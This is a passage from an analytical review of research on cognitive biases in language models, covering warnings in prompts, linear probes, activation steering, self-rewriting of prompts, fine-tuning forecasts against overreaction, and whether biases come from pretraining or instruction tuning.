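*CogBias* puts its warnings at the start of the question or within it. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), a benchmark of remedies for social bias, puts its warning at the end of the user's query and names the type of bias to avoid. A company that deploys a model would more naturally put a warning in the system instruction, since it can't edit every question. The position could matter because a system instruction may be thousands of words away from the misleading number or phrase.

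No experiment appears to have compared the same warning about a cognitive bias in the system message and in the user's turn. The nearest evidence comes from VALIGN, whose text worked best as a system instruction. But that text isn't a warning about anchoring or overconfidence, and one result from small open models isn't enough to show where such a warning would work better.

Moving a warning also changes the format of the conversation, which can itself affect a model. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its study of biased users by comparing a biased user turn with a neutral one and with no user turn. This separates the effect of the biased content from the effect of having a turn at all. A test of placement could do the same by putting either a warning or a neutral text of equal length in each position. The warning's effect in each position would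 then be the difference between the results with the warning and those with the neutral text.

### Probes: reading an instruction from the activations

To look inside the models, *CogBias* used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to tell, from one token's activations at one layer, which of two kinds of prompt the model has read. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe gives the probability of the first kind as

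$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ assigns a weight to each number, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. With only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (1.5, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the sum inside the brackets is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on 80% of the prompt pairs, and the remaining 20% serve as the test. *CogBias* trained separate probes for each of the 80 layers in Llama and Qwen, always at the prompt's last token.

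The first probes correctly distinguished prompts with a warning from prompts without one more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layers and for all 30 judgment biases. *CogBias* treats this accuracy as a reason for suspicion. A network has done little processing by its first layer, so the probes were probably detecting the presence of the extra text.

For the second attempt, both prompts in each pair contained guidance about the same mental shortcut. In the judgment pairs, the guidance in one prompt was that such heuristics "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers", and in the other that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy, which *CogBias* presents as evidence that the models represent the biases themselves.

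That conclusion goes too far, because the two versions still use different words. Each version's wording is the same for every question in a family, so a probe can succeed by detecting which of two fixed passages the model has just read. Testing it on new questions doesn't rule this out, since they contain the same two passages. *CogBias* also shuffled the labels and found that accuracy fell to about 50%. This shows that the original result wasn't luck, but it doesn't show what the probes had detected.

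The probes became less accurate once the models started to write. *CogBias* applied them to each new token and measured how well their outputs separated the two conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For answer order in Llama, the probes detected the guidance almost perfectly after the model had read the prompt, but they scored only 0.52 as it wrote its answer.

The probes provide no evidence that a bias remains inside the model after a warning corrects its answer. They compare activations under two instructions, whereas a hidden bias would show up as a difference in activations between prompts with and without the biasing detail. They also read the activations before the model answers, so they don't single out the cases in which a warning corrected the answer.

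A better test would start with questions on which a warned model gives the same answer after a high anchor as after a low one. If a probe could still distinguish the two anchors, the model would have retained the number, but it may have to represent a number in order to disregard it. The test would therefore also have to show that the anchor affects, say, the probabilities of the other answers, and that removing its trace changes them. The weighted average that Owusu and colleagues calculated from a model's probabilities is closer to what this test requires.

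### Steering: subtracting a direction

For activation steering, which VALIGN also uses, *CogBias* first averages the activations over all the prompts that encourage a bias, then over all those that discourage it, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction $v$ that points from "distrust the shortcut" to "trust the shortcut". After scaling $v$ to length 1, the procedure subtracts a multiple of it at every token in one layer:

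$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the state $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1, 4)$, and the state $(1, 4)$ becomes $(-1, 4)$. VALIGN's removal step would turn both into $(0, 4)$. Steering shifts every state by the same amount, so it can overshoot when a state has little of the unwanted direction.

At the strongest settings that *CogBias* recommends, steering reduced the bias score (the share of biased responses) by 26% to 32%. This reduction may not depend on the direction learned for bias. *CogBias* repeated the procedure with 100 random directions at a strength of 1.5. For judgment biases in Llama, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.121 and the random ones by 0.111 on average. In Qwen, the learned direction lowered it by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.123. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight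 combinations of model and bias family. *CogBias* nevertheless describes the learned directions as consistently better, although they did better in five combinations and worse in three.

Directions learned from one family also worked about as well on the other families. The simplest explanation, which *CogBias* considers, is that any large enough disturbance lowers the score. For judgment questions, a response counts as biased if the trigger changes it, so a model too disrupted to take in the trigger would look unbiased. A preliminary experiment came close to this when steering reduced the bias score to zero at high strengths, but accuracy on ten questions such as "What is the capital of France?" fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of only 0.5, and to 0% at 1 and above.

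*CogBias* later measured more carefully how much steering hurt performance on 25 benchmarks, but mostly with much weaker steering than it had used for the 26% to 32% reductions. The table compares the two settings.

| Family and model | Strength for the 26–32% reductions | Strength in the benchmark test | Bias reduction at that strength | Average benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, Llama | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 |
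| Judgment, Qwen | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Information processing, Llama | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 |
| Information processing, Qwen | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Social, Llama | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 |
| Social, Qwen | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Response, Llama | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 |
| Response, Qwen | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities at a steering strength of 0.1, but its bias fell by only 5% to 9%. The benchmarks don't show how strengths of 2.6 or 3.0 affect Llama's abilities. Qwen's 19-point loss came with a 13.5% reduction in judgment bias, less than half the headline figure, and stronger steering would probably have lowered its scores further. Losses at Qwen's two strong settings were widespread, including one of 50.5 points on medical exam questions. Some benchmarks couldn't show a loss because the unsteered models scored close to zero on them, probably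 because of formatting problems.

The more promising results are for Qwen, where steering reduced social and response biases by about 15% with almost no loss of performance. But without a comparison with random directions at the same low strength, it's unclear whether even these reductions depend on the direction that *CogBias* found.

### Letting the model rewrite the question

Unlike steering, rewriting a question doesn't need access to a model's internals. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues introduced a simple version called self-help, in which the model rewrites the prompt to remove anything that might bias a reader, then answers the new version. *BiasFreeBench* applies the same idea to system prompts as well as users' queries.

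*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a prompt contains several biases, a single rewrite often misses some of them. Its method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD), has three steps. The model first splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each one may contain a bias. If it flags any, it names the biases and explains its reasons. Finally, it uses this analysis to rewrite the prompt while keeping the task. It repeats these steps until it finds no more bias, and then answers.

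The questions asked whether a sentence about monetary policy was "hawkish" or "dovish", whether a medical finding held, or how a legal rule applied. Lyu and colleagues added sentences that favoured the wrong answer. Their "availability bias" sentence says that 70% of the questions have that answer, their "bandwagon bias" sentence says that most people choose it, and their "loss aversion bias" sentence says that wrongly choosing the other option will bring severe punishment. Single-bias prompts contain one of these sentences and multi-bias prompts contain all three.

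In one multi-bias prompt, the model has to classify a statement that large trade deficits could trigger disruptive changes in prices and exchange rates. The correct answer is "contractionary", but three planted sentences favour "expansionary": a claim about 70% of the questions, a threat, and a statement about what most people think. Self-help removed the claim and turned the threat into a request to answer "without fear of punishment", but it kept the statement about what most people think, and the model answered wrongly. SACD deleted all three sentences, and the model answered correctly.

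The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three subject areas. The warning was "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias."

| Remedy | GPT-3.5, one bias | GPT-3.5, three biases | GPT-4o, one bias | GPT-4o, three biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 8.3 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.2 | 26.1 | 64.4 | 38.1 |
| Warning | 66.2 | 8.0 | 70.6 | 27.7 |
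| Self-help | 65.8 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 83.3 |
| SACD | 83.9 | 78.1 | 93.0 | 92.7 |

These questions have correct answers, so they test warnings more clearly than the judgment questions in *CogBias*. On average, the warning helped both models against a single bias. It did not help GPT-3.5 against three, and in some cases it lowered accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on medical questions with a bandwagon sentence fell from 71.4% to 54.0%.

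GPT-4o's results also show that a model can recognize misleading sentences and still be misled by them. With three planted sentences, it answered only 9.3% of questions correctly, but it reached 92.7% when finding and removing those sentences was a separate task. Its weights were the same in both cases. A general warning apparently did not get it to use this ability while answering.

Self-help did nearly as well as SACD for GPT-4o when there was only one bias, so the extra steps matter mainly for weaker models and multi-bias prompts. Lyu and colleagues removed the steps one at a time in GPT-3.5. Without the first step, which also controls the repetition, accuracy on multi-bias finance questions fell from 84.8% to 64.8%, while single-bias accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement came in the first round. In finance, for example, average accuracy rose 26.9 points in that round and 9.0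 more over the next two. Three full rounds take nine model calls before the answer.

The planted sentences made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. Each one is separate from the question, so deleting it leaves a complete prompt, whereas the slant in a vivid story may run through every sentence. Lyu and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the same questions without the planted sentences, so it's impossible to tell whether SACD fully restored the models' performance.

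Some of these sentences would also be useful if they were true. Suppose that a model starts from even odds, reads the question and becomes 60% sure of option A. If 70% of the answers really are B, the odds of A become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.64,$$

a probability of about 39%, so the model should switch to B. The penalties can likewise be a good reason to choose the safer option. Deleting such statements raised accuracy in this experiment because they always pointed to the wrong answer. In a medical question, the same habit could remove the frequency of a disease, which a good diagnosis depends on.

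A model may also detect biases that aren't there. Yang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, found that Llama2-7B-Chat labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased, even though it was good at identifying biased content on BBQ. That is an old, small model, and the test concerned social stereotypes. But SACD begins with the same kind of judgment, and Lyu and colleagues tested it only on prompts that contained a planted bias. A fair test would include prompts with no bias and prompts whose statistics are true and relevant.

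## Forecasting: a warning, a role and fine-tuning compared

Few experiments compare prompts and fine-tuning on a task with a known best answer. Gao, Jiang and Yan did so in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, using forecasts by the open model Qwen3-32B. They tried giving the model a role, warning it about the bias by name, and fine-tuning it on correct forecasts. The role didn't help, the warning helped somewhat, and fine-tuning removed most of the error from forecasts one step ahead. The fine-tuned model's forecasts two steps ahead were still poor, and the tests were similar to the training data.

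### Too much weight on the latest number

The bias is overreaction, also called extrapolation bias, which means giving recent data too much weight in a forecast. A common example is investors expecting a share to keep rising because it has just risen. Overreaction resembles anchoring because one number pulls the estimate too far. But the latest value of a series is usually informative, unlike the number on a slot machine, so the remedy has to give it the right weight, since a model that learned to ignore it would also forecast badly.

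Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found the bias in GPT-4o. In each of 1,283 contests that people had entered on a forecasting website, the model ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. By the paper's measure, it extrapolated about three times as strongly as the people did, and just as much when the prompt described the same numbers as changes in cash flow. It was also overconfident about single stocks, since its 80% ranges contained the next month's return only 69% of the time.

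Real returns have no known best forecast, so Gao, Jiang and Yan began with artificial series. They borrowed the design from an experiment with about 207 people that Afrouzi and colleagues published in 2023. Each value in a series is a fraction of the previous one plus a random shock:

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). The persistence $\rho$ is the fraction that carries over from one value to the next, and the shocks $\varepsilon_t$ have mean zero and standard deviation 20. If $\rho$ is 0, the values are independent, so past values don't help predict the next one. If $\rho$ is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the latest value.

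Because the shocks average zero, the rational forecast is $\rho x_t$ for the next value and $\rho^2 x_t$ for the one after. If the persistence $\rho$ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the forecasts are 20 and then 8. A forecaster who treats the persistence as 0.8 would forecast 40 and then 32.

### Measuring overreaction with revisions

The model sees 40 past values and forecasts the next two. Then the next value appears and it forecasts again, so it forecasts most values twice. The change between the two forecasts is the revision. The error is the actual value minus the later forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan estimated how the error depends on the revision:

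$$\underbrace{x_{t+1} - F_t x_{t+1}}_{\text{error}} = a + b\,\underbrace{\left(F_t x_{t+1} - F_{t-1} x_{t+1}\right)}_{\text{revision}} + \nu_t$$

Here $F_t x_{t+1}$ is the forecast of $x_{t+1}$ made in round $t$, $a$ is a constant, and $\nu_t$ is the residual. A negative slope $b$ means upward revisions tend to go too far.

Suppose the persistence is 0.4, the last value was 10 and the new one is 50. A rational forecaster raises the forecast for the next value from 1.6 to 20, which is that value's average, so the expected error is zero. A forecaster who assumes a persistence of 0.8 raises it from 6.4 to 40. The next value still averages 20, so an upward revision of 33.6 comes with an average error of −20. Over a long series, this forecaster's slope would be −0.34.

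However, the size of the slope is a poor guide to the size of the bias. A forecaster who assumes a persistence of 1 overreacts even more, yet has a slope of only −0.30. Random mistakes also make the slope negative, because a mistake that pushes the later forecast up raises the revision and lowers the error.

### Two prompts and 30,000 examples

One prompt added the sentence "You are a sophisticated rational investor." The other told the model to avoid extrapolation bias, which it defined as giving too much weight to recent data and too little to longer patterns or a possible reversal. Unlike the general warning in *CogBias*, this one named the specific error.

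To fine-tune the model, Gao, Jiang and Yan generated 128 series for each of six persistence levels, which gave about 30,000 examples. They used LoRA to train the model to produce the rational forecast for each example. They tested every version of the model on 1,248 forecasts per level from series not used in training. The table gives the slopes.

| Persistence | No remedy | Role | Warning | Fine-tuning |
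|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

All the slopes with the role or the warning are statistically significant, and none are after fine-tuning. The warning reduced the slope by about half at a persistence of 0.8 but by only 4% at 0, where the latest value should have no influence.

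The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because neither prompt explained how to make a better forecast. The model could have estimated the persistence from the 40 values and multiplied, but only the training examples showed the result. A fairer comparison would have put this rule, or a few of the training examples, in the prompt. The rule might not have helped, though. In a similar experiment with graphs, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that detailed information about how a series arises could make forecasts worse.

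### What the slopes leave out

The spread of the forecasts is easier to interpret than the slopes. An AR(1) series has a long-run standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Rational one-step forecasts should have a standard deviation $\rho$ times as large, and rational two-step forecasts $\rho^2$ times as large. The table compares these values with the standard deviations of the model's forecasts.

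| Persistence | One step, rational | One step, before | One step, after | Two steps, rational | Two steps, before | Two steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

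Before training, the one-step forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves, as they would if the model repeated the latest value. The prompts may have encouraged this by asking for the expected change instead of the next value, since answering "no change" assumes a persistence of 1. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the slope was still −0.260 on a random walk, where "no change" is the right answer.

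After training, the one-step spreads are close to the rational ones. This is better evidence for the fine-tuning than the slopes are, especially at a persistence of 0, where the right forecast never changes and any variation in the forecasts is error.

The two-step forecasts improved much less. At a persistence of 0 they should always be 0, but after training they averaged 6.0, up from 3.0 before, with a standard deviation of 12.1. The regression doesn't penalise either fault. Its constant absorbs the average error, and the extra variation actually brings the slope closer to zero. When the persistence is 0 and the two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other, the slope is

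$$b = -\frac{V_1}{V_1 + V_2},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the one-step and two-step forecasts. The spreads in the table give −0.44 before training and −0.10 after, close to the reported slopes. If the trained model's two-step forecasts had been as steady as its one-step forecasts, the formula would give −0.5, although the one-step forecasts would be exactly the same. So at this level the slope is near zero partly because the two-step forecasts are bad.

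*Behavioral Economics of AI* used a more direct measure, the persistence implied by a model's forecasts. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the implied persistence was close to the true value in forecasts one step ahead but showed human-like bias in forecasts further ahead. Smaller models were biased even one step ahead. This difference is a reason to test short and long horizons separately.

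The test series were new, but they had the same format, average, shock size and persistence levels as the training series. The results show that the model did not merely memorise its examples, but this is the easiest test of a lasting fix. They don't show how the model would handle a persistence of −0.5, a series that varies around 300, or a request for the next value instead of the change. Gao, Jiang and Yan argue that LoRA preserves the model's general abilities, but they report no test of them after training.

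### Stock returns: a bias removed or a pattern learned?

The stock experiment included a larger shift, from one period of market history to another. Qwen3-32B received 12 months of returns for a company in the S&P 500 index, without names or dates, and forecast the next month's return. Gao, Jiang and Yan trained it on returns from 2001 to 2011, used those from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 51,724 forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

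They then estimated how much weight the forecasts gave to each past month. A weight of 0.394 means that a return 10 percentage points higher last month raised the forecast by 3.94 points. The last column gives the slope when they used the forecasts to predict actual returns. Forecasts of the right size would have a slope of 1.

| | Weight on latest month | Weight on month before | Slope against actual returns |
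|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.394 | 0.111 | −0.074 |
| Role | 0.430 | 0.138 | −0.068 |
| Warning | 0.234 | 0.070 | −0.098 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.120 | −0.062 | 0.136 |
| Actual returns | −0.048 | −0.020 | |

The role slightly increased the weight on the latest month. The warning cut that weight by 41%, but the resulting forecasts were still in the wrong direction on average.

Fine-tuning reversed the weight, so the model expected a stock that had just risen to do worse. Gao, Jiang and Yan call this a correction because stock returns tend to reverse over short periods. But the trained model's weight is two and a half times the weight in actual returns, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Judged by returns during the test period, the model overcorrected.

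The weight also doesn't show that the model has stopped overreacting in general. Its training targets were actual returns, so it could have learned that stocks reversed between 2001 and 2011 and applied that pattern to every series. A model without the bias would predict a reversal or a continuation depending on which the series tends to show. Giving the stock-trained model the AR(1) series would have tested this, but the paper reports no such test.

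The new forecasts were somewhat useful, since they were positively related to returns in a later period. But they explained only about 0.1% of the variation and were far too optimistic. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched actual returns, to 2.9%, or from about 14% to 41% a year when compounded. The regression on past returns could not show this error, just as the AR(1) regression did not show the constant error in the two-step forecasts.

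### Can a prompt correct a bias in the weights?

Gao, Jiang and Yan attribute their results to how models are trained. Models learn from financial journalism, analyst reports and investor forums, which are full of claims that recent trends will continue, and human feedback can then reinforce the habit. They argue that the bias is therefore in the weights, which a prompt doesn't change, so the bias "cannot be corrected by reframing the input alone".

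The conclusion doesn't follow. Everything a model does depends on its weights, including how it responds to a warning and whether it can multiply 50 by 0.4. The same weights can produce a biased forecast after one prompt and a sound one after another. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the paper treats the failure of its prompts as evidence that the bias is in the weights, then uses the bias in the weights to explain why prompts fail.

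One theory of how models use their prompts makes the gap clearer. As *Everything Is Prediction* sets it out, a model that has learned from many kinds of text first infers which kind it is reading and then predicts accordingly. With a finite list of patterns $z$, the prediction is

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p(\text{next} \mid z)\;p(z \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose one pattern, learned from market commentary, predicts 50, and another, learned from statistics textbooks, predicts 20. If the prompt makes the commentary pattern 80% likely, the average prediction is 44, and if a different prompt makes it 20% likely, the average is 26. The weights store both patterns in both cases. Real models fit this theory only partly, since the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions when it shouldn't. But the theory shows how a prompt could still change the effect of a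 bias stored in the weights.

The experimental evidence also contradicts the strong form of the argument. The paper's own warning cut the weight on the latest month by two fifths, and in another setting restating probabilities nearly removed a framing effect. The large models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* were presumably trained on plenty of market commentary too, yet their one-step forecasts were close to rational without special training. Even if pretraining is the main source of such biases, as other experiments suggest, that wouldn't show how much a prompt can reduce them.

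Chen and colleagues make a weaker, more plausible claim that human biases and sound reasoning are both embedded in a model's parameters, which makes it hard for a prompt to bring out only the good patterns. They asked GPT-4o whether the stock market would rise over the next six months and tried several additions to the prompt. A general instruction to avoid human biases had little effect. A short summary of research on how investors extrapolate worked best, cutting the coefficient on the latest month by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21.

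GPT-4o also seemed unable to adjust to the series it was given. When Chen and colleagues used simulated returns, the coefficient on the latest month was 6.6 for returns that strongly tended to continue, 6.4 for random ones and 5.9 for returns that strongly tended to reverse. A prompt that makes a model discount recent data by a fixed amount would improve forecasts for some of these series and worsen them for others. The model needs to find the right weight for each series, and it may learn to do that better from worked examples than from a warning.

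But fine-tuning doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned before. LoRA only adds a correction to the original weights, and that correction isn't guaranteed to work on inputs unlike the training examples. Chen and colleagues likewise say that fine-tuning in general can't easily eliminate the influence of the broader training data.

### Learning from educated guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how far such training carries over to new tasks, though not whether it reduces other biases such as anchoring. In each of five rounds of their flight-booking task, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The model has to infer which of 624 possible sets of preferences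 the user has.

Bayes' rule gives the best way to do this. The Bayesian Assistant, a small program, first treats all 624 sets as equally likely. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of each set by how well that set predicts the choice, then rescales the probabilities. If a user picks a ten-hour flight for $100 over a four-hour flight for $750, sets in which price matters more than time become more likely. The program picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, stayed at 37% throughout, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Chain-of-thought prompting did not meaningfully improve its accuracy.

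Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models in two ways. One set of training conversations used the user's actual choices as the answers. The other used the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. They trained the models only on the flight task but tested them on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round for each task.

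| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemma, correct answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Gemma, Bayesian guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama, none | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| Llama, correct answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| Llama, Bayesian guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen, none | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen, correct answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen, Bayesian guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

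The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task but different features, so it is a fairly small shift. The shopping task is a larger shift because it uses descriptions of real products and a much wider range of preferences. The gains on shopping are substantial, although models trained directly on that task did better still. But all three tasks require the model to infer a user's preferences from repeated choices, so the results don't show that it became better at other kinds of forecasting.

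Wrong guesses teach better than right answers because the right answer depends on information that the model doesn't have. In the first round, nobody could know what the user wants. The Assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so a model can learn the rule behind it. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, the AR(1) targets were rational forecasts, while the stock targets were actual returns, which consist mostly of unpredictable movements. This may be one reason the stock forecasts were worse.

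In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the training had changed inside Qiu and colleagues' models. In the main tests, on Gemma, the version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice.

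Linear probes could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the Bayesian one. As the *CogBias* results showed, a probe alone doesn't prove that a model uses the information. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore replaced part of the model's internal state with the average state for a particular kind of user, for example one who strongly prefers low prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the Assistant's would have changed and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian version met this test 77% of the time, the other version only 52%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the Bayesian version, whereas in *CogBias* random directions worked about as well as the learned ones.

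These results suggest that the training built an estimate of the user's preferences that the model partly relies on. They are much stronger evidence against a hidden error than a better score alone, but they are narrow because the internal tests used only the flight task, including some variants with reordered evidence or some random user choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for less structured tasks.

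### Training on probabilistic programs

The Bayesian Assistant works only because someone could list every possible set of preferences in advance. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write training problems about sport, healthcare and other subjects, such as a tournament with a few known results and a question about one player's strength. The model then turned each problem into a probabilistic program, which describes how chance and unknown quantities could have produced the observations. Running the program gives a probability for every possible answer.

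Most of these answers were numbers from 0 to 100. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models on the whole distribution, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k p_k \log \hat{p}_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the program's probability for the answer $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ is the model's. This is the logarithmic score, averaged over the program's uncertainty, so the model does best by matching the program's probabilities.

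Models that trained only on sport also made better estimates in healthcare scenarios. The subjects differ, but the same procedure generated both kinds of problem, and the "true" answers are only as accurate as the programs behind them. Existing benchmarks are a harder test. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Expected calibration error is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. "Rescaled" refers to the untrained model after temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts a single number for each benchmark to make all the model's probabilities more or less extreme.

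| Benchmark | ECE, untrained | ECE, rescaled | ECE, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 78.6% | 79.6% |
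| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Flight recommendations | 0.467 | – | 0.218 | 37.8% | 39.3% |

Calibration improved on every benchmark, but accuracy rose only slightly. Training on the same scenarios with only the average of each distribution helped calibration much less, so the model seems to have learned something from the spread of the answers. Rescaling the untrained model did better than the training on three of the five benchmarks where the two were compared. But rescaling has to be tuned separately for each benchmark, whereas the training carried over to questions it hadn't covered.

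The model may have carried over mostly caution from its training. A model that has learned to spread its probabilities more widely will be less overconfident on almost any subject, whether or not it reasons better. The flight results fit this explanation. The training cut the model's average logarithmic penalty from 2.91 to 1.25, which is still worse than the 1.10 it would get by giving each of the three flights a probability of one third. The model had stopped being confidently wrong without learning much about what the user wanted. Qiu and colleagues' Llama model, which was trained on the flight task itself, reached 75% accuracy.

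## Where the biases come from: swapping the fine-tuning data

Gao, Jiang and Yan blamed overreaction mainly on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But they tested a finished model, which had also gone through instruction tuning and other later training, so their experiment can't show which stage was responsible. The stage matters for remedies because a bias from a modest amount of fine-tuning data might be easier to train away than one from pretraining. Experiments that swap fine-tuning data between models suggest that differences in their biases come more from pretraining than from fine-tuning, though instruction tuning can still make models more biased overall.

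### Biases that appeared after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models, which have only had pretraining, with their tuned versions. One of its tests measured the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that is worth more on average. A control question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The test question offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. A model that maximises expected value should choose the $4,000 gamble both times. The bias score is the share of answers that pick $3,000 in the test question minus the share that pick it in the control.

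Mistral-7B scored 0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.29 after. In the GPT-3 family, the base model scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned version 0.24 and a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback 0.67. Most scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, also rose.

However, a base model may score zero because it can't do the task. In a test with product choices, the GPT-3 base model almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. Adding a few unrelated questions and answers to the untuned Mistral's prompt to show the format raised its certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. So Mistral may have had this bias before tuning, though the other base models still scored low with such examples. Tuning also doesn't always add errors. Kraishan cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues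 in which intuitive mistakes common in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

### The same training with different seeds

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining, instruction data and chance. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers have published their training data and methods. OLMo's instruction data is Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, while T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. To save computing time, they trained with LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

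They ran each fine-tuning three times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and here it set the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. They then scored each model on 32 biases, including the 30 in the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores indicate human-like bias. With 1,000 tests per bias, they treated scores within 0.088 of zero as neutral.

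The table gives the scores for anchoring and framing, including those for models trained on each other's data.

| Base model and data | Anchoring, three seeds | Average | Framing, three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 (its own) | 0.14, −0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.52 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.13, 0.09, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.47 |
| T5, Flan (its own) | 0.16, 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 | 0.11 |
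| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.28, 0.29, −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.13 |

The variation between seeds, which Itzhak and colleagues describe as moderate, is large compared with the biases. For OLMo trained on Tulu-2, the standard deviation across seeds averages about 0.10 over the 32 biases, while the average score is only about 0.11 from zero. Across seeds, its scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Overall accuracy on the MMLU exam questions hardly changed.

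A researcher who tests a remedy with a single training run could mistake random variation for an effect of the remedy. OLMo's anchoring score, for example, was 0.14 with one seed and −0.03 with another. Averaging over seeds helps somewhat. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own fully fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

### Exchanging the instruction data

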